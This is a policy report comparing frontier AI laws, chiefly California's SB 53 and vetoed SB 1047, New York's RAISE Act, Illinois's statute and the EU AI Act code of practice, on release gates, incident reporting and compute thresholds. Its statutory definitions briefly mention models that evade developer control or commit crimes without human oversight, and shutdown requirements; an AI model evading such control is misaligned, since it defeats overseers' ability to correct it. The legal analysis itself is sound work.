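# Release Approval, Continuing Disclosure and Incident Reporting in Frontier AI Law

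## Licences, release gates and continuing duties

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A few companies build them, and laws specific to them deal mainly with rare but very large harms. California's SB 53, reproduced in the AGORA legislation database as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's or user's control.

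A law can block a model's release until someone has decided that it is safe enough, or it can allow the release and impose duties on the developer that last as long as the model does. Several proposals between 2023 and 2025 would have taken the first approach. The laws that California and New York then passed, and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act, rely more on the second. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* contrasts California's SB 53 with "pre-approval systems". SB 53 requires companies to explain publicly how they develop and check their strongest models, and to report serious incidents to the state.

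In this report, a licence is permission that a developer must obtain from a public authority before training or releasing a model. A release gate is any condition that a model or its developer must meet before release. Either a public authority or the developer may decide whether the condition is met. A licence to release a model is therefore a release gate, and a company's own rule against launching a dangerous model can be one too. A continuing duty is an obligation that applies throughout a model's life, such as repeated risk assessment, updated disclosure or incident reporting. A law can impose both release gates and continuing duties.

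### From disclosure to licence

Suppose a developer finds, a week before launch, that its new model can break into well-defended company networks. What happens next depends on which regulatory tools the law provides.

Disclosure restrains the developer least. The law lists the topics, and the developer decides what to write about them. SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a model, and large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments and the results. Our developer would have to summarise what it had found, but could then launch without anyone's approval. If it publishes nothing, or makes a materially false statement about the risk, the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

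Incident reporting duties begin with an event rather than a launch. In US aviation, for example, an aircraft's operator must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of an accident or of certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls. The notice gives investigators facts they can use to prevent further accidents, and is separate from the licensing of aircraft and pilots. AI incident reporting works in much the same way. The developer judges whether an event fits the statutory definition and, if it does, must tell the state within 15 days in California or 72 hours in New York. Officials review the report, but neither statute lets them take the model off the market because of it. A developer whose model has not yet caused harm may have nothing to report.

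A duty to follow one's own plan goes further, but how far depends on the plan. SB 53 obliges a large developer to write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, which explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the same duty. The developer chooses its commitments when it drafts the framework, and the attorney general and a court decide afterwards whether it met them. If the framework rules out launching a model with serious hacking ability until better safeguards are ready, an early launch is a violation and carries a fine. A developer that committed only to a review would have to complete just the review. The developer can also rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change.

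On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law. It was the first to require developers to retain an independent auditor every year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits start on 1 January 2028 (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). The auditor must have expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflicts, and decides whether the company has substantially complied with the law. A bad finding is made public in summary and goes to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It may seriously damage the company's reputation, but it could come months after the hacking model went on sale.

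Under a self-applied gate, the developer decides before release whether its model meets a condition for release, and does not proceed if it fails. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU code that deals with the most advanced models, contains such a gate. Companies that sign commit to set criteria for acceptable "systemic risk", the EU's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models, and to proceed only if they determine that the model's risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess it again. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the companies choose for themselves how much risk to accept, but must fix the criteria beforehand, which makes them harder to loosen just before a launch. The gate still has an obvious weakness, because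 the company that judges the model has a commercial interest in releasing it.

A government power to stop a release lets a public authority make the decision without requiring every developer to wait for approval. Under the AI Act, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it (European Commission, *Article 93*). *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes withdrawal and recall as the most extreme of a graduated set of powers that starts with requests for documents. Fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, back these powers. The authority chooses when to act, and the developer may go ahead until it does. The power is a release gate only if the authority uses it before a model is released.

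Under a licensing system, a company cannot release a product until a regulator approves it. A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States, for example, must first submit its trial results to the Food and Drug Administration, whose reviewers decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks. If they refuse, the company cannot sell the drug, though it can run more trials and apply again. After approval, the manufacturer must keep reporting side effects, and the agency can withdraw its approval. If AI models needed a similar licence, our developer would have to persuade an official that the hacking ability was under control before it could release the model.

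New York's law bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have a current disclosure statement on file and have paid their share of the supervising office's costs. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. The requirement resembles a licence, but the statement need not describe what the model can do, and the office does not approve or reject the model. It is strictly a release gate, since a developer must satisfy it before launch, but any company can do so easily. Counting release gates is therefore not very informative unless one also considers what each gate tests.

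The order of the scale is rough for a similar reason. A company with a demanding framework may be more tightly bound than one that has agreed to a release gate but set a low standard for passing it. Similarly, a recall power that officials never use does little to restrain anyone.

### Two arguments from surprise

Much of the argument over release gates concerns capability surprise, in which a model shows an ability that developers or regulators did not expect or had not detected. The argument has two versions, which differ on where that ability comes from.

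The original surprise argument starts from pretraining, the main training run in which a model learns from a very large body of data. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) presented an influential version of the argument, called the Unexpected Capabilities Problem, alongside two other problems, one about safeguards and one about the spread of models. The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. As developers train models at larger scale, abilities appear that nobody predicted and that tests may miss.
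2. Some of these abilities could seriously endanger public safety.
3. Safeguards on a released model do not reliably prevent harm, least of all harm that nobody foresaw.
4. A released model can spread quickly to criminals and hostile governments.
5. Oversight therefore has to begin before release, without waiting for harm to occur.

On this version, the dangerous ability is already in the model on the day of release, even if no one has found it. A release gate is attractive because a good enough test could find the ability before then. But the fact that such an ability can go unnoticed is also a reason to doubt that the tests are good enough.

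The revised surprise argument concerns abilities that people add to a model after pretraining. They can add them through post-training, which is further training such as fine-tuning or reinforcement learning; through scaffolding, which is software that gives a model tools, memory or the ability to act in many steps; or by letting the model reason for longer when someone uses it. For example, a language model that has to answer straight away will usually get the product of two ten-digit numbers wrong. If the same model is connected to a program that runs code, it can write one line of code and return the right answer without any change to its trained parameters.

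How much can such additions achieve? *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) proposed a way to measure them, the compute-equivalent gain: the factor by which a developer would have to increase pretraining compute to get the same improvement. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites a review of 16 methods, which generally cost less than 1% of the compute that went into pretraining and improved models about as much as five times more pretraining would have. Take a model whose pretraining used 10²⁶ operations. For fewer than 10²⁴ further operations, a typical method would bring it to roughly the level of a model that took 5 × 10²⁶. These are general figures across different methods, so they do not predict what one method will do for one dangerous task. Still, they explain why people who worry about surprise no longer look only at the main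 training run. The revised argument then goes:

1. Post-training, scaffolding and longer reasoning can add substantial abilities to a model after its pretraining.
2. They cost little compared with pretraining, so many people besides the original developer can apply them.
3. New techniques keep arriving after release, and nobody can list them in advance.
4. What a model can do therefore changes during its life, and oversight has to continue through that life.

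The second premise needs qualifying because who can apply a technique depends on access to the model. Anyone with an account can build scaffolding around a model that a company offers online, but retraining it without restriction requires a copy of its parameters.

A single test before release is open to this argument because it measures a model together with certain tools and a certain amount of computing per answer, and other people can change both after release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades companies' safety plans, quotes one developer that prepares its test version to account for tools and scaffolding "in the current ecosystem". This is sensible, but it doesn't account for tools that appear later. The paper also asks for more detail about reasoning models, because users can often make these more capable by using more computing on each answer.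 If our developer's model fails a hacking test in March and passes it in September with a better set of tools, the March result was correct at the time but is now out of date.

A tester can allow for later improvements by leaving a safety margin. The EU code requires one that takes into account "capability improvements after the time of assessment". Choosing its size means guessing the strength of techniques that do not exist yet. A margin that is too small fails when a good technique arrives, and one that is too large keeps harmless models off the market. The difficulty comes from testing only once, not from release gates themselves. A licensing authority could require a new test every six months or after every major upgrade.

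### The laws in outline

The four main instruments differ in legal force, and not all of them apply yet.

| Instrument | Legal force | Start date | Supervising body |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California (signed 29 September 2025) | Binding state law | 1 January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; attorney general enforces |
| RAISE Act, New York (final version signed 27 March 2026) | Binding state law | 1 January 2027 | New office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general brings civil actions |
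| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Binding EU law | 2 August 2025; enforceable from 2 August 2026 for new models and 2 August 2027 for older ones | AI Office of the European Commission |
| EU general-purpose AI code of practice (published 10 July 2025) | Voluntary | Upon signature | AI Office |

Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended law as close to SB 53 in many respects. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the new office can also make its own rules, so the duties may grow. The EU deliberately set enforcement to begin later than the rules themselves. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) announced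 a delay of one year for new models and two years for existing ones, meaning those on the market before 2 August 2025.

The EU AI Act's *Article 55* legally requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. It does not specify how companies should do this. The code of practice, which contains the self-applied release gate, fills in the detail. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes the code as a voluntary tool for showing compliance. A company that declines to sign, as Meta did, must still meet the Article 55 duties that apply to its models and use other adequate means to show the Commission that it complies.

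Two questions remain. The first is whether continuing duties replaced release gates. In one sense there was little to replace, because the licensing proposals never became law. The EU code also contains a gate of its own, and the US federal government began to intervene in model releases in 2026. The second question is whether capability surprise explains the turn towards continuing duties, and whether it justifies that turn. It could justify the turn without explaining it, since legislators may choose a good policy for reasons unconnected with the best argument for it. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), for instance, presents SB 53 chiefly as a way of generating evidence for later policy, a purpose it could serve even if models' capabilities never surprised anyone.

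## Licensing and release bans proposed from 2023 to 2025

In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung and 23 co-authors, made a detailed case for regulating frontier models, including by licensing. Some of them worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, others at universities and think tanks, and being listed as an author did not commit anyone to every claim. The paper supported licences only under certain conditions, and its proposed scheme also included many of the continuing duties that state law now imposes.

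### The conditional case for a licence

A model's overall error rate tends to fall smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but its score on a particular task can jump. *Frontier AI Regulation* gives modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi as examples, and concedes that researchers disagree about whether such jumps are real. Other surprises came after release. Users found that they could improve a model's answers just by asking it to reason step by step. Years after OpenAI deployed GPT-3, a user discovered that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction. The paper also lists fine-tuning and external tools among the ways to give a released model new abilities. Because the 2023 paper contained both the original surprise argument and the revised one, it is hard to argue that the original led people to licensing and the revised one later led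 them away from it.

"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" (Anderljung et al., 2023) described three ways to make developers follow safety standards: voluntary certification, a supervisory authority with power to impose fines, and a licence. Unlike fines, which follow a violation, a licence can prevent one. A developer would have to show that it met the standards to get a licence for wide deployment, and keep meeting them to retain it. The paper suggested that a licence to develop models might also be useful, because thieves can steal a model before its release and companies use models internally before they sell them. Such a licence might require good security and a risk assessment before each training run. The paper cited two US precedents, the special certificates for experimental aircraft and the programme that requires laboratories holding dangerous pathogens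 to register and accept inspections.

They thought licensing would make sense only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and weaker tools looked inadequate. Requiring licenses for the models of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the risk. They also feared that regulators without enough expertise would fall under the industry's influence, and that rules written too early would be hard to change. For the time being, they suggested that governments encourage safety standards and consider ways to learn more about what developers were doing.

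However the rules were enforced, a developer's risk assessment would determine how it could release a model. If a model posed severe risks that safeguards could not reduce with enough confidence, the developer should not deploy it. If testing found no severe risk but left real uncertainty, the developer could release the model under close monitoring, and might drop the extra restrictions after about a year if no problems emerged.

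After release, the developer would repeat a light version of the risk assessment regularly, for instance every three months, and again before any large update. Each assessment would account for new ways of enhancing the model. The developer would also collect incident reports and keep the ability to withdraw the model at short notice. A developer that has published a model's parameters cannot withdraw it, since other people have copies, so the proposal was to hold back the parameters until publishing them appeared safe. In a survey of 51 experts cited in the proposal, 98 percent agreed that leading AI companies should assess risks before deployment, and 97 percent agreed that they should keep testing for dangerous capabilities afterwards.

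### Licensing in Congress

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had already raised the idea before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023. According to ABI's *OpenAI CEO calls on Government to Regulate AI*, he told senators that the government "might consider a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for developing and releasing models above a threshold of capabilities. The written testimony, as quoted by SiliconANGLE (2023), was looser because it proposed "licensing or registration requirements", and a company can usually register just by supplying its details, as it does in New York's disclosure statement.

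Some senators were receptive to Altman's offer. The law firm Pillsbury counted the Democrats Richard Durbin, Peter Welch and Cory Booker and the Republican Lindsey Graham among those who supported a new federal AI agency.

In September the subcommittee's chair, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, published an outline for a law. The first of its five headings, as CSET lists them, was a licensing regime run by an independent oversight body. That body could audit companies that applied for licences, according to Crowell's *Oversight of AI*. The senators wanted licensing to cover "sophisticated general purpose AI models (e.g. GPT-4)", as quoted in DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or “high risk” AI models* (2023), and models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. GPT-4 was already on the market, so their proposal covered the kind of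 model for which Anderljung and the other authors thought licensing premature.

It is less clear how strict the licence would have been. Akin Gump's *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023) summarised the same provision as a duty to register with the oversight body. A full bill would have had to specify what an applicant must prove and when the body could refuse a licence. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023), but Congress never enacted the licensing regime.

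### California's SB 1047

California's legislature took a different approach in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. In early versions, a developer's duties depended on a judgement it made before training. The bill first called this a "positive safety determination" and then, in the April print (California Legislature, *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence*, 2024), a "limited duty exemption". To claim it, a developer had to be able to reasonably exclude the possibility that its model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one, allowing for a safety margin and for modifications after training. A developer that could not do so could still train the model but had further duties, such as building the means to shut it down.

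The developer had to vouch for the model's abilities before training began. It was odd to require this of anyone who accepted the original surprise argument, which was that nobody could predict those abilities in advance.

The early bill also created a Frontier Model Division in the state's technology department. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, its duties included reviewing developers' annual certification reports, issuing guidance and advising the attorney general on possible violations. The developers did the certifying themselves, so the division was not a licensing office. An Assembly committee then proposed to drop the exemption, place the division under a new Board of Frontier Models and require outside audits, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1047*. The version that both houses had passed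 by the end of August kept the board but removed the division.

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), imposed duties from before training until after release. Before training a covered model, the developer had to protect it against theft and misuse and be able to carry out a full shutdown. A full shutdown meant stopping training and every copy of the model under the developer's control, but not copies held by others. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted version and put senior staff in charge of following it. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for critical harm, how those tests dealt with post-training modifications and when the developer would order a shutdown.

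Before releasing a model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If there was an unreasonable risk that a covered model would cause or materially enable a critical harm, the developer could not release it or use it internally for anything except training, evaluation or legal compliance.

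SB 1047 would have required the developer of the hacking model to judge whether it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. For cyberattacks, that meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from attacks on critical infrastructure. This would not have amounted to a licence, because a developer that considered the risk acceptable could have launched the model without applying to anyone. It would have had up to 30 days after the model's first use or release to send the attorney general its first statement of compliance, so customers could already have been using the model by then. From 2026 an independent auditor would have checked the company's compliance every year, but would not have had to approve individual launches.

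An attorney general who disagreed with the developer could have sued. If the violation had caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30 percent for a later violation. The attorney general could also have asked a court for an injunction to stop a dangerous model. The nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved official guidance and regulations on audits and on which models the law covered, but the bill gave it no power to approve or reject a model.

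The commentator Zvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, stressed that the bill used reasonable care, the ordinary common-law standard, and that nobody had to "prove" a model safe. That reading fits the bill, under which courts assessing reasonable care were to consider the quality of a developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how the developer compared with others making similarly powerful models. None of these factors was conclusive, so a company could not have excused itself simply by pointing to equally careless competitors.

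SB 1047 therefore set a condition for release without requiring a licence. The developer decided in the first instance whether its model met the condition. Unlike the EU code, however, the bill itself defined the condition, and a court could hold that the developer had judged wrongly.

### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill selected models. It covered only the largest and most expensive ones, while smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so he thought it could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. He argued that regulation had to be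 based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, and had to keep pace with the technology.

Newsom's complaint about high-risk settings conflicts with *Frontier AI Regulation*, which had argued that rules for particular sectors would miss some of the worst risks of general-purpose models, because dangerous abilities could reach users whom nobody could identify in advance. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous even if most customers use it to draft emails. Newsom's complaint is stronger as an argument about the burden on developers, who would have had to meet the bill's requirements however harmless most uses of their models were.

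The objection to size thresholds is harder to see as decisive, because a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it and sets the same threshold as SB 1047, 10²⁶ operations. But a crude threshold arguably does less damage in a law that demands less of the companies it covers.

Newsom's veto blocked the release ban, but his letter did not argue against licensing or single out the release ban, the shutdown capability or the audits for criticism. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and called for safety protocols, "proactive guardrails" and enforceable consequences for bad actors.

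### New York's original RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). Its text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. As in California, the ban also covered most of the developer's own use of the model.

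Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage. The model also had to either contribute to a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or act with no meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime. The ban could therefore apply to the model that can break into company networks if the danger was that it would attack networks by itself, but probably not if the danger was that it would give a human hacker precise instructions. SB 1047 expressly covered such instructions.

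The Future of Privacy Forum discussed the ban under the heading "Strict Liability". That label is too strong, because strict liability usually means that a defendant must pay however careful it was, and here a court would still have had to find the risk unreasonable. But the ban depended on the risk and did not mention the developer's care, so a company that had tested thoroughly but misjudged the risk might still have broken the law.

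New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it, required a developer to write a safety and security protocol before deploying a model, send a redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, and implement safeguards against unreasonable risk. The developer did not need anyone's approval to release the model. The attorney general could seek an injunction and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The original bill also required outside auditors, but legislators removed that requirement before passing it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

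Governor Kathy Hochul wanted a much weaker law. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) described her proposed changes as a complete rewrite, though legislative leaders managed to strengthen some of them. Hochul signed the June text on 19 December 2025 after the leaders agreed to amend it. The signing memo, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* reproduces, referred to "certain clarifications", including published frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours, but did not mention the release ban.

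The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) nevertheless repealed the whole original article and replaced it with one that has no ban on deployment at unreasonable risk and no general duty to implement safeguards against such risk. Instead, a large developer must describe in its framework how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model, and then do what it has described. The maximum penalties fell to $1 million and $3 million, and the section on violations no longer mentions injunctions.

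Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists changes to the definition of a large developer, the penalties and the start date, but omits the change to the release ban. A reader could therefore easily miss how much the amendments changed. The paper also describes the core transparency requirements as largely intact, which is fair.

At least one change disadvantaged developers. The original Act counted harm inflicted by another person against a developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in causing it and that person's conduct was foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities. The amended law dropped both conditions, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

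The original Act was to take effect on 19 March 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives 27 March as the date Hochul signed the amendment, so New York seems to have had a statutory ban on unsafe releases for eight days.

### What there was to replace

| Proposal | Condition | Who would decide | Place on the scale | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
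| Altman's testimony, May 2023 | Licensing or registration, plus testing, above a capability threshold | Government | Licence or registration | No law |
| *Frontier AI Regulation*, July 2023 | Compliance with safety standards, for the highest-risk models | Public authority | Licence, if evidence justified it | Policy proposal |
| Blumenthal-Hawley framework, September 2023 | Licence for advanced general-purpose models and high-risk uses | Independent oversight body | Licence | No law |
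| SB 1047, early version, April 2024 | Before training, rule out hazardous capabilities or accept further duties | Developer | Self-assessment that determined the developer's duties | Amended |
| SB 1047, final version, August 2024 | No unreasonable risk of critical harm | Developer, then a court if the attorney general sued | Self-applied gate with a standard set by statute | Vetoed September 2024 |
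| RAISE Act, June 2025 | No unreasonable risk of critical harm | Developer, then a court if the attorney general sued | Self-applied gate with a standard set by statute | Signed December 2025; ban repealed March 2026 |

Continuing duties replaced licensing in proposed bills, but there was no licensing law for them to replace. Congress, California and New York never enacted a general licence for frontier models, and the EU's AI Act does not contain one. Licensing had dropped out of these bills well before SB 53. The last scheme in the table that would have made developers ask for permission dates from September 2023, and the California and New York legislatures considered bans that developers would apply to themselves. The federal interventions of 2026 did not come out of any of these proposals.

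The continuing duties were there from the start, so "replaced" is also misleading. SB 1047 would have required developers to re-evaluate their safeguards every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The original RAISE Act had an annual review and the same 72-hour deadline. Legislators in both states kept altered versions of these duties and removed the release ban. Of these jurisdictions, only New York removed such a ban from a statute that the governor had already signed.

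Under the final SB 1047, California's attorney general could have argued that launching the hacking model was itself illegal, even if the developer's own safety plan allowed it. New York's attorney general can act under that state's amended law only if there is a missing document, a false statement, an unreported incident or a breach of the developer's own framework.

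## Which developers and models the laws cover

The state laws apply only to developers of very large models. AGORA's copy of SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, which are basic computer calculations. A foundation model must have broad training data, general output and a wide range of possible uses, so a program that only forecasts the weather is not covered, however much computing its training took.

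A "frontier developer" is anyone who starts to train a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, that much computing on it. It becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers must write safety frameworks and summarise their risk assessments. Smaller ones publish a much shorter report and notify the state of critical safety incidents. A start-up with billions of dollars from investors but little revenue could therefore train one of the world's most capable models without having to write a safety framework under California's law.

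Legislators raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Morrison Foerster notes that New York's 2026 amendment adopted the same figure, replacing a test based on computing. New York's law covers models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, and exempts academic research at accredited colleges there. An engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also contains both numbers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the enacted law's core requirements as substantially the same as California's and New York's.

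The EU's threshold is ten times lower, and it has no revenue test. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the threshold, which may be before training ends. To seek an exemption, the provider must supply evidence that the model is less capable than its size suggests. Good safeguards are not grounds for an exemption, and the provider's duties continue while the Commission decides.

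The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The criteria include benchmark results, the size of the training data and the model's reach, such as whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. No state official has a comparable power.

### What counts towards the total

SB 53 counts the computing power used for the original training run and for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other ..." that the developer applies to "a preceding foundation model". Without these words, a developer could have argued that only pretraining counted. New York and Illinois copied this wording almost exactly.

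Suppose a developer uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations to pretrain a model and another 4 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training process rewards good answers. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so the model crosses the state threshold during post-training. If the developer planned both stages from the start, it was already a frontier developer when pretraining began, because the definition includes computing it intends to use.

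Now suppose that the developer skips the reinforcement learning and improves the model in other ways.

| What the developer does after pretraining | Training total | State line (10²⁶) | EU line (10²⁵) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 × 10²⁵ | Below | Above |
| Reinforcement learning with 4 × 10²⁵ operations | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Above | Above |
| Builds a new scaffold | 7 × 10²⁵ | Below | Above |
| Allows ten times more reasoning per query | 7 × 10²⁵ | Below | Above |

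The scaffold and the longer reasoning add nothing to the total because neither is training. This would be true even if customers' queries used more computing in a year than the whole training run. But if the developer saved the longer reasoning and trained the model on it, that training would count.

The EU guidelines are more detailed. Providers generally count all the computing that contributes to a model's capabilities. If a provider generates 100 private samples of synthetic data and trains on the best ten, it must count the computing used to generate all 100. Providers can leave out computing used for safety tests, failed experiments and generating publicly accessible synthetic data.

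For many language models, a provider can estimate the total with a simple formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the number of operations, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 23 trillion tokens comes to about 6.9 × 10²⁵ operations, close to the pretraining figure in the example. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30 percent.

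### Modifying someone else's model

Many companies fine-tune models they did not build. In the Commission's view, such a company becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' rule of thumb is that the modification must use more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

Suppose a company downloads a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which puts the one-third threshold at 10²⁵. If the company uses 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations for further training, it becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk and must notify the Commission and assess the risks itself. If it uses 3 × 10²³, or 1 percent of the original total, it takes on neither duty. Yet the revised surprise argument is largely about post-training that uses about that much compute or less.

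If the company does not know the original total and cannot estimate it, the guidelines instead use a third of the EU's own threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk. A company that used 5 × 10²⁴ operations to modify the same downloaded model would therefore be a provider only if it could not work out the original figure.

The Commission justifies the rule by saying that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the risk. It acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold and calls the rule "primarily forward-looking". Its *General FAQ* presents the high threshold as a benefit because most fine-tuning will not trigger these obligations. The guidelines do not bind companies or courts, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

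The state laws have no such rule, and their definitions are somewhat unclear. Suppose a start-up takes a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and adds 2 × 10²⁵ of its own. The result appears to be a frontier model, since the total includes the original run. But a frontier developer is someone who has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount, and the start-up has used only a fifth of it. The start-up could plausibly argue that it has no duties under these laws.

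### New versions of the same model

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a new transparency report when it deploys "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", so a single report can't cover every later version.

The statute does not specify how large a change has to be. Large developers must explain in their frameworks how they determine that a model is "substantially modified enough" to need a new report. They might use a jump in test scores or a certain amount of extra training. The attorney general can hold a large developer to the standard it chose, since it must comply with its framework, but a lax standard will produce few reports. Smaller frontier developers also owe transparency reports, but they do not have to write frameworks, so they have no definition to follow.

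The phrase also does not settle whether adding a scaffold can count as a modification. If the developer of the hacking model connects it to better tools, the model may break into more networks, but the developer could say that it has not modified the model because the parameters are the same. A framework based on changes in capability would probably require a new report, while one based on extra training would not. New York's supervising office may be able to clarify this for its own state, because the New York State Senate's text lets it adopt rules to implement the law.

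The EU mostly avoids the problem. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of its large pretraining run as part of one model's life, and expects the provider to assess systemic risk throughout. A provider cannot escape this duty by calling an update minor, though it may still disagree with the AI Office about how much new testing an update needs.

### Models used only inside the company

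In all three states, a model can be a frontier model without going on sale, because the definition depends only on training. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, but giving outsiders access mainly for development or evaluation does not count. A developer that kept the hacking model for its own engineers would therefore not have to produce a transparency report. If it were a large developer, its framework would still have to address the risks of internal use, and it would have to send the state regular summaries of its assessments of those risks. The summaries are due every three months by default. California lets the developer set a different reasonable schedule, while New York's office must agree to any change.

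The EU Act's obligations fall on companies that place a model on the Union market. The Commission's examples of this include a company using a model only internally, if that use is "essential for providing a product or service" to others or affects people's rights in the EU. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, therefore warns companies not to assume that an unreleased model is out of scope.

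If a company used the hacking model to run the security of an online service it sold in Europe, the Act could well apply. It is less clear whether the Act applies if the company uses a model only to speed up its own AI research. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and the Commission says each case needs its own assessment. The state laws are clearer on this point because they cover internal use for any purpose.

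### Capability without more training compute

The main objection to these thresholds is that scaffolds, longer reasoning and better training methods can make a model more capable without more training compute. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged that more efficient training may reduce the compute needed to build a model capable of catastrophic harm. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes a comment that cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that developers can reach frontier capabilities with less compute.

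Distillation, in which a developer trains one model to imitate another, raises a similar difficulty. The EU count leaves out the computing used to train the imitated model, so a small model could gain some of a large one's abilities while its own count stayed low. CERRE's *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025) also criticises the EU's reliance on a single quantity as a departure from the Act's original technologically neutral approach.

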